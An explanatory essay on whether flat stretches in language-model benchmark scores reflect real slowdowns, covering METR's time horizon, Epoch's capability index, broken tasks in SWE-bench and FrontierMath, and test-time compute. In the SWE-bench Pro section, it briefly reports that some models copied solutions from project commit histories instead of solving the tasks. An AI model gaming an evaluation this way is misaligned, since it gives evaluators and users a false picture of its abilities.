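# Whether plateaus in language model capability are reliable signals of a trend

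## What counts as a plateau and how capability is measured

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind newer programs that write software with little supervision. Researchers track their progress by giving successive models the same tests and plotting the results against release dates. A plateau is a period in which such a measure rises much more slowly than its earlier trend. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope that the trend will hold. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors studying one chart in particular for signs that the boom is tapering off.

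The chart comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It shows the length of task each model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several new models between February and May 2026, ending on 8 May with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos was still the last point when the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) redrew the chart in October, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A line through the best result to date would have been flat for half a year. Then, on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that capabilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and had become harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's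 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had added tasks that take people far longer and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

Someone looking at the old chart in September could not tell from the flat line alone whether the models had stopped improving or the measurements no longer captured their progress.

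### What "plateau" can mean

People who say that language models have plateaued may mean that the newest models perform no better than last year's. They may instead mean that models are still improving, but more slowly than before. Or they may mean that each extra unit of compute (the computation used to train or run a model) improves performance less than it once did.

A plateau can mean that capability has stopped rising or that its growth has slowed. Over the same period, the first is just growth slowing to zero, but people judge the two over different periods. The best result on record stays flat between model releases, and if the next release lands on the old trend line, long-run growth has not changed. Growth can also slow without a long flat stretch. A measure that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, and if the doubling time lengthens to seven months, it still more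 than triples.

Whether returns to compute have fallen is a separate question from whether yearly progress has slowed. Progress per year equals the improvement from each doubling of compute multiplied by the number of doublings that year. If the improvement per doubling halves while the number of doublings per year doubles, a chart of capability over time stays straight and doesn't show that returns have fallen.

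Measured quality can also stay flat while training gets faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train the same small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that training time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes after 82 improvements, a 33-fold speedup. A chart of the finished model's quality would be flat over that period, even though the same hardware could complete 33 times as many training runs in an hour.

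Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's own development work. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot verify much of this. If METR is right, a forecaster who tracked only compute would have missed the acceleration.

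### How developers make and run a language model

Language models use compute at several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numerical settings (its parameters) after each error. Most of its general knowledge comes from this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results, which is easiest to arrange when a program can check the answer. Developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was an early example. Long reasoning requires additional compute when the model answers, which researchers call test-time compute.

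A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To repair a program or search a set of files, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, keeps a memory of earlier steps and returns the result of each action so the model can choose the next one. The model and scaffold together are called an agent, and METR tests agents. Its staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks and choose a scaffold that suits it. METR says they then run the agent six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and generated text, and afterwards check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough budget.

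Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance out of a fixed model. It matters because capability means what a model could do under good conditions, while a chart shows only scores, each from one test under one set of conditions.

### Benchmarks and the frontier score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the score is usually a percentage. The frontier score is the best score any model has reached by a given date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) traces it using only models that did strictly better than every earlier release.

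A frontier score records the best result so far, so it cannot fall on an unchanged test. A new model that does worse than its predecessor only lengthens the flat stretch, and readers have to look at individual models to find such reversals. The timing of releases also matters, since a company that splits one large advance into five small ones adds more points to the chart. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with the data prepared in three other ways, including one that interpolates between record-setting releases to account for this, and its main conclusions held. Gaps in coverage are harder to correct. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the strongest models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a measurement.

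Percentages are also limited in a more basic way, because they stop at 100. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, testers move to a harder benchmark whose scores cannot be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that this leaves no way to plot a long-term trend. No single percentage scale can cover both GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely write a coherent paragraph, and a model that writes working software. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem, in quite different ways.

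### The time horizon

METR's answer was to take its scale from outside the tests. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times (for some tasks the researchers had to estimate it). Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Success became rarer as t grew, and for every model the researchers fitted a logistic curve to that decline:

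P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The fit gives two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the curve crosses 50% at task length h. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the curve falls around that point.

An 80% chance of success requires β · (log h − log t) to equal log 4, about 1.39 in natural logarithms. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on 24-minute tasks and a 20% chance on ten-hour tasks.

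A curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot bend separately at its two ends. As a result, METR (2026) points out, better performance on tasks near the 20% mark can lower a model's 80% horizon. A dip in the 80% horizon could therefore come from a model that got better at hard tasks.

Agents usually finish the tasks they complete much faster than people do, so the horizon does not measure how long a model works. It also does not guarantee success on any particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original scale. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common currency for very different kinds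 of task, but notes that models struggle with some simple spatial problems and quickly complete other work that would take people an extremely long time.

The measure places models on a single trend line, from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, release dates play no part in estimating the individual horizons, so the method does not build in the exponential growth. The values do depend on the task suite. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the horizons of models it had already measured changed, mainly because the tasks had changed. A trend can be read only within one version of the suite, and only up to the length of its longest tasks.

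### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles benchmark results, builds its index from existing tests and times nobody. The method comes from educational testing, where item-response theory estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

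score(m, b) = σ(a_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a set to 1, a model scores 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 95% at three units, and 99% at five. Going from three units to five adds only four percentage points, so a benchmark with scores near the maximum is a poor measure of the strongest models' ability.

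Epoch AI estimates the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that together best fit a large table of scores, which has many gaps because few models take every test. Two models that never took the same benchmark can be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. The index can therefore continue when a benchmark becomes too easy to separate the top models, provided that harder benchmarks with enough overlap have been added.

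The units of Epoch AI's capability index have no meaning outside the index. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so twenty points is the difference between those two models. This doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, or that any particular piece of work becomes possible at 150. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a tradeoff, because not tying the index to an external quantity such as human time lets it combine many benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret.

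### Ranks and distances

A model with a higher percentage score is probably better at whatever the test samples, but it is harder to say how much better. A rise from 50% to 60% is twice as many points as a rise from 90% to 95%, but it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while the smaller rise multiplies them by slightly more than 2. Neither way of measuring the improvement is more correct than the other. A standing objection to all charts of benchmark scores is therefore that the scores rank models but do not measure the gaps between them.

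The ECI and the time horizon only partly answer this objection. The ECI assumes that the same logistic curve fits every benchmark, and a different curve would give somewhat different distances on its scale. The time horizon is measured in minutes of human time, but whether equal multiples of that time are equal steps in difficulty has to be tested. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve in place of METR's straight-line assumption. Difficulty for the models rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

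How large a gain looks also depends on whether it is measured in hours or doublings. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. That step added as many hours as all the progress from GPT-2 to the previous leader, but it was only one of about fourteen doublings since GPT-2. The confidence interval on the estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings. Lee concludes that the model was better than its predecessors but that nobody could say by how much.

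The choice of scale matters more for some claims about plateaus than for others. If no newer model beats the older ones on a sound test, the level has stopped rising on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. But claims that growth has slowed, or that compute buys less improvement, depend on the distances between scores, which a change of scale can alter. Stretching the upper part of the scale can make a slowdown look like steady growth, and compressing it can make steady growth look like a slowdown.

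A change in the pace of progress is more credible when measures built in different ways show it at the same time. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, but a single straight line fit the results from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be.

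### Possible causes of a flat or falling line

When test scores stop rising, or a new model scores below an old one, the cause may lie in the test. It may no longer have enough sound questions to separate strong models from stronger ones, or its scale may leave no room at the top for a difference to show.

A plateau may result from how the testers ran the model. They may have given it too little time to reason or too few attempts, or used a scaffold that was tuned for an older system and doesn't suit the new one.

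A plateau may be limited to one source of progress. For example, larger pretraining runs may have stopped improving models while reinforcement learning still does. Its gains may or may not extend to tasks that software can't grade.

A plateau may also mean that the models really are improving more slowly, under any reasonable test and setup. In that case, the question is how far we can use a curve fitted to past results to predict where the slowdown leads. These causes can operate together, and a real slowdown is hard to recognise until someone has checked the others.

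## Test ceilings, faulty questions and the choice of scale

Benchmark scores can plateau even while models improve at a steady pace. Suppose each new model makes half as many errors as the one before, and four successive models score 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The gains shrink from ten points to five to two and a half, so the line on a chart flattens.

Converting scores to log odds removes most of the flattening. The log odds of a score p are log(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Scores of 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5% become 1.39, 2.20, 2.94 and 3.66, with steps of 0.81, 0.75 and 0.72 between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index is built on this scale.

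Converting scores to log odds has drawbacks. On a test of 500 questions, one more correct answer raises the log odds by about 0.01 at 80% and by about 0.08 at 97.5%, so luck on a few questions changes the result far more at high scores. Using log odds also means assuming that a perfect model would score 100%. If 2% of the questions have wrong answer keys, a model that answers everything correctly scores 98%, and log odds level off at 3.89 however much models improve. Researchers call a test saturated when its remaining questions no longer separate strong models from stronger ones, and faulty questions can cause this well below 100%.

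### Faulty questions on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from public Python projects. For each task, the model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. It changes the code without seeing the tests, and it succeeds only if every test passes. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older collection and removed those with visible problems.

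By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the dataset were responsible. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the tasks and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers then reviewed each one.

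They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In about 49 of them, the tests required some detail of the repair that the description did not mention. For example, a solution to one pylint task passes only if it contains a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the instructions. In about 26 more, the tests checked for additional work that the description left out. One sympy task describes a single fault but tests for three, because the original change fixed all three at once. The other seven had assorted problems.

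Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the full set of 500. A model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would therefore solve 418 tasks and score about 84%. The best model scored 80.9%, about 14 tasks fewer.

On the raw percentages, the six months of progress raised the log odds from 1.09 to 1.44. If 418 is the true maximum and the models passed only sound tasks, the scores become 89.6% and 96.8% of what was achievable, and the log odds rise from 2.15 to 3.40. That gain is more than three times as large, which makes the slowdown look smaller.

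The second calculation assumes that no model passes a faulty task, but OpenAI's own evidence contradicts this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the Django project had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which suggests that the project's release notes were in its training data. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task, and each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to pass tasks they have seen in training, but it does not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

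If a model scored 80.9% and 31 of the tasks it passed were faulty, it would have solved only about 89% of the sound tasks. More than 40 sound tasks would remain unsolved instead of 14, so a plateau at that score would be rather more informative about the model.

Later scores went above the ceiling. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, against 80.8% for its earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Even if Mythos solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed about 51 of the 82 faulty ones. Exposure in training could explain this, as could skill at guessing what a project's maintainers would have done, which is a real ability but not quite the one the benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers may also have been too strict, and some of the 82 tasks merely hard. Anthropic used a Claude model to estimate the probability that each submission came from memory, and concluded that memorisation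 did not explain the improvement. Since Anthropic was assessing its own model, the question remains open. The jump to 93.9% is therefore weak evidence of how much coding ability grew, just as the earlier slow rise to 80.9% was weak evidence that it was levelling off.

### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic tasks built in much the same way. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI also audited this test and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the set. Panels of five engineers, working in parallel, found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

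If no model could pass a broken task, the ceiling would be between 66% and 73%, but the best score was 80.3%. Part of the reason is that some tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Counting those tasks as passable raises the ceiling to about 75% to 77%, which is still below the best score. Copying may explain some of the remaining gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored record of past changes, instead of working them out.

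A count of a benchmark's faulty questions does not by itself show whether its scores are too high or too low, because overly strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them. A steep rise in scores on such a benchmark therefore needs as much checking as a plateau.

Faulty questions had a similar effect in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original problems, most of which would take a specialist hours, and a program checks each answer against a stored one. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 127 runs by various models on the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers. Together, the runs solved 165 of them, or 57%. Extrapolating from the falling rate of new solutions, Epoch AI estimated that even unlimited runs would not raise the figure above 70%. It allowed 10% for faulty problems, which it considered conservative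 because it then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. That left about 20% of the problems apparently beyond the models of the time.

The allowance for errors was much too small. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

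The October 2025 estimate that 70% of the problems were within reach cannot be right in its original form if a third of them had fatal errors, because the two groups add up to more than the whole set. Either fewer problems were within reach, or some solutions matched the stored answers to faulty problems. If none of the 165 solved problems was fatally flawed, the models had already solved about 85% of the sound ones. If the flaws were spread evenly across solved and unsolved problems, the figure stays at 57%. Someone who saw scores level off on the old set could not have known which figure was closer to the truth.

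Smaller defects in the testing process can also affect scores. The hardest tier of the old set had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a grader fault on one of them affected the scores of GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. Grok 4 scored 2% when Epoch AI tested it in July 2025, but connection failures hit 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI's rules generally counted these as wrong answers.

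### Progress that a scale hides

A scale can also hide progress at the low end and then show it all at once. This happens when a task has many steps and the tester gives credit only if every step is right. If a model completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of k steps with probability p^k. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% therefore raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 61%.

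The table follows a series of imaginary models, each of which makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

| Success per step | Score on 10-step tasks | Score on 100-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 96% | 66% | 2% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.75% | 98% | 78% |
| 99.875% | 99% | 88% |

The underlying improvement is the same in every row. Yet on the long tasks the models seem not to improve at first, then to improve rapidly, and then to slow down. On the short tasks they seem to have little room left to improve just as their long-task scores start to rise rapidly. Two observers using different tests could look at the same models in the same year, and one could report a stall while the other reported a breakthrough.

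Epoch AI uses the formula to explain why a model may be able to solve a problem that no run has solved. If a problem has ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of completing each one, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts and needs 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. It would almost certainly fail the problem on an ordinary test, which allows one attempt. If the model improved to 80% per step, it would succeed about 11% of the time.

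In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues, collected tasks on which small models performed at chance level and models above a certain size did much better. It called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the small models could not have predicted them. In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. A sum with a four-digit answer counts as correct only if all four digits are right, so a smooth gain in accuracy per digit turns into a sudden gain in the score. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong characters, the improvement was gradual. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had listed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives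 credit for a near miss.

In an essay the same year, Wei replied that people often care about the strict score, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't answer Schaeffer and colleagues' point about prediction. Du, Zeng and colleagues made a stronger challenge in 2024, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by their pretraining loss, the error a model makes when predicting text, and found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. Some jumps therefore still appear when the scale is changed, so a forecaster cannot assume that every plateau hides smooth progress.

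*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) challenges claims that larger models were bringing diminishing returns by calculating how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to one half. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, that number is log(0.5) / log(p), or 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 138 at 99.5%. The more accurate model scores only slightly higher on a short test, but it can handle tasks twice as long.

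They also tested whether real models behave this way. They gave each model a list of words with numbers attached, told it at every turn which words to look up, and had it keep a running total, so that neither planning nor missing knowledge could cause failures. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even where smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per step fell as the run went on, partly because models became more likely to make a mistake when they could see their earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before each answer largely did. The simple formula therefore overestimates how well models do on long tasks if they don't reason this way, and it may underestimate models that can notice and repair their errors.

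### How METR's tasks ran out

METR's time horizon has no built-in maximum, but measuring it requires tasks that the best models fail. None of the 228 tasks in METR's suite was longer than 30 hours, and by March 2026 METR was warning that the suite was saturating.

METR explained in a research note that month that a model in the middle of the range has plenty of easier and harder tasks to constrain its fitted curve, while a model near the top has little data from harder tasks. For a model near the top, the point where the curve crosses 50% therefore depends heavily on the slope, which the shorter tasks largely determine.

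A model's estimated time horizon can fall even when its results improve. METR showed this by artificially changing the results for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. When every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes was replaced with a success, the horizon fell to nine hours. Without those failures, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

A mistake in METR's own code worked through the same mechanism. The fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. A chart combining values from before and after the correction would have shown a slowdown in growth caused only by the correction.

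Other choices move the estimate by more. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model scored highly on a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The recorded task lengths are uncertain too. METR found that about 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Because of this noise, the longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, and a rough correction lowers the Opus 4.6 figure by 25% to 40%.

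These results mostly stay inside METR's wide confidence intervals, so they don't overturn the long trend from seconds to hours. But they matter a good deal for judging a flat stretch of a few months among the strongest models, because the gap between 12 hours and 7 hours 11 minutes is about three quarters of a doubling, or roughly five months of progress at the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found.

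A model's repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian point out that if the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but in METR's data 83% are. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight independent observations, and making the estimates much more precise would require more tasks.

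Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. This matters for plateaus because where difficulty is nearly flat, a small gain in ability lets a model complete much longer tasks, and its horizon rises sharply. They estimate that a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length. Correcting for this mostly affects models of the GPT-4 generation, and for the strongest models their curves and METR's nearly agree.

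Conversely, if difficulty rose unusually steeply over a range of tasks, steadily improving models would appear to stall. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight-line relationship found so far between task length and difficulty should hold beyond 30 hours. They do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. When they plotted the models' estimated ability instead of their time horizons and rescaled it, the points almost exactly matched METR's published values. The chart may therefore track ability on the test suite more accurately than it tracks hours of human work. If so, a bend at longer task lengths could come from the conversion into hours rather than from the models.

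### Telling a ceiling from a slowdown

The most useful check is to read the questions that the best models still fail. If most of them are faulty, the benchmark has little room left to show improvement. This is slow work, though OpenAI and Epoch AI both found that AI models can now do much of the first pass. Auditing only the failures can catch tests that reject good answers, but it misses tests that accept bad ones, because those tasks are recorded as passes. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently, so it provides little evidence about whether the tests for the other 362 were too lenient.

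Checking which questions account for a higher score also helps, as Epoch AI proposed for FrontierMath. Gains on problems that some earlier run had already solved show that models have become more reliable, while gains on problems that no run had solved show that they can do something new. The same records help interpret a flat score, since the total does not show whether a model is solving new problems while losing others to bad luck or a changed setup.

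Statistical noise is the first thing to check when scores appear to plateau. On 500 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If only overall scores are compared, two models must differ by about five points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, although comparing their answers question by question can detect smaller differences. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 19%, plus or minus 6 points, on FrontierMath's hardest tier. A run of similar scores on such a small set of questions is consistent with either no progress or quite a lot.

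Running the same models on a harder test can show whether the easier one was saturated. If newer models score consistently higher than older ones on the harder test, it was. The equivalent for the time horizon is to plot how often successive models succeed at tasks of fixed lengths, say one, four and 16 hours, as Nguyen and Fithian do. The success rate on the longest tasks may still be rising when the time horizon estimate has become too uncertain to interpret.

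If progress in the models themselves were slowing, there should still be many sound questions that the best models solve only some of the time, and each new model should do little better on them than the last, whether the scale is percentages, log odds or success per step. SWE-bench Verified could not have shown this in February 2026, because the leading model had only between 14 and a few dozen sound tasks left to solve. The exact number depends on how many faulty tasks it had passed, and nobody had published a count.

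## How computation at answering time changes scores

Scores can plateau well below the maximum, even on a test with sound questions, if testers always run the models the same way. Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and every token takes computation. Testers usually cap the number of tokens or allow only one attempt per question. Raising those limits can increase the same model's score.

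### Ways to spend more computation on an answer

The most direct way to use more computation at answering time is to let the model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps before answering, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next. This lets it split a problem into parts, notice a mistake and go back. Longer reasoning usually helps on hard problems, though it sometimes lowers accuracy.

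Repeated sampling relies on chance instead. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%.

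Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k attempts. It becomes a usable score only if someone can tell which answer is correct. Majority voting selects an answer without a checker by taking the one that occurs most often. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and the most common wrong one 20%, voting over many attempts is almost certain to succeed, but it is almost certain to fail if those figures are reversed. Accuracy under voting therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is right.

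A model can also generate many candidate answers and use a checker to select one. Programmers can run tests on code, and software can verify a formal proof. For most other work, the only automatic checker is another trained model, which makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 2% of the candidates are right, about two thirds of the accepted answers will be right. If only 0.02% are right, about 2% of the accepted answers will be right, and generating more candidates does not raise that share.

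### The first measurements

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of problems that models solved at least once in up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The benchmark's tests identified the successful repairs, but a new bug has no such tests until someone writes them.

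Extra attempts help much less without a reliable checker to pick out correct answers, as their results in mathematics show. On a sample of competition problems, the coverage of a small Llama 3 model rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from majority voting or a trained checker rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The same answers thus produced a steep rise or a plateau, depending on whether the researchers counted any correct answer or had to select one. More attempts also don't help if the model has no chance of solving a problem. Pythia, a family of older models, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts each.

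In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how far extra computation at answering time could replace a larger model. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on competition mathematics, after training it further to revise its answers or to judge individual steps because existing models did both poorly. They sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and picked the best method for each level. Revision worked well on easier questions, where the first attempt was often nearly right, while harder questions benefited more from searching across different approaches.

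Matching the method to the question's difficulty gave the same accuracy as plain repeated sampling with a checker, with about a quarter of the computation, not counting the computation used to measure difficulty. On questions that a model sometimes solved, extra test-time compute could help it beat a model 14 times larger. On the hardest questions, extra test-time compute helped very little, and more pretraining worked better. The 2024 evidence suggested that test-time compute mostly amplified abilities a model already had.

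Comparisons between methods also depend on whether the budget is measured in tokens or time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, report that longer reasoning needs fewer tokens than majority voting to reach the same accuracy, but that voting could reach it up to 1.6 times faster because its attempts run in parallel.

### ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. People find these puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

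Language models made almost no progress on the ARC-AGI benchmark for years, even as developers made them much larger. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark.

Search methods built around language models were already scoring higher than the models alone. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. The puzzle's worked examples provide a partial check, since a program that gets them wrong cannot be right. This method scored 43%, and ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists its cost as $40,000. That December, Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% for $2,900 by repeatedly selecting and varying such programs. By comparison, ARC Prize lists 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet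 and 18% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

Later in December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3. It scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles with six attempts per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize puts the cost at $26 per puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger, compared with about $5 to pay a person. These dollar figures are uncertain. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the estimate for the larger run rose from about $3,000 to possibly $30,000 in early 2025. The current figure is based on the number of tokens used and the later list price of another model, o3-pro.

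The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens and the larger one 5.7 billion, but both averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The larger run used more tokens because it made about 170 times as many attempts, not because it reasoned for longer in each. The additional attempts cut the share of puzzles answered wrong from 24.3% to 12.5%.

Those extra attempts account for 12 of the 82 points between GPT-4o and the best o3 result. The other 70 are harder to divide between training and computation at answering time, because OpenAI had trained o3 to use that computation to reason at length. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare.

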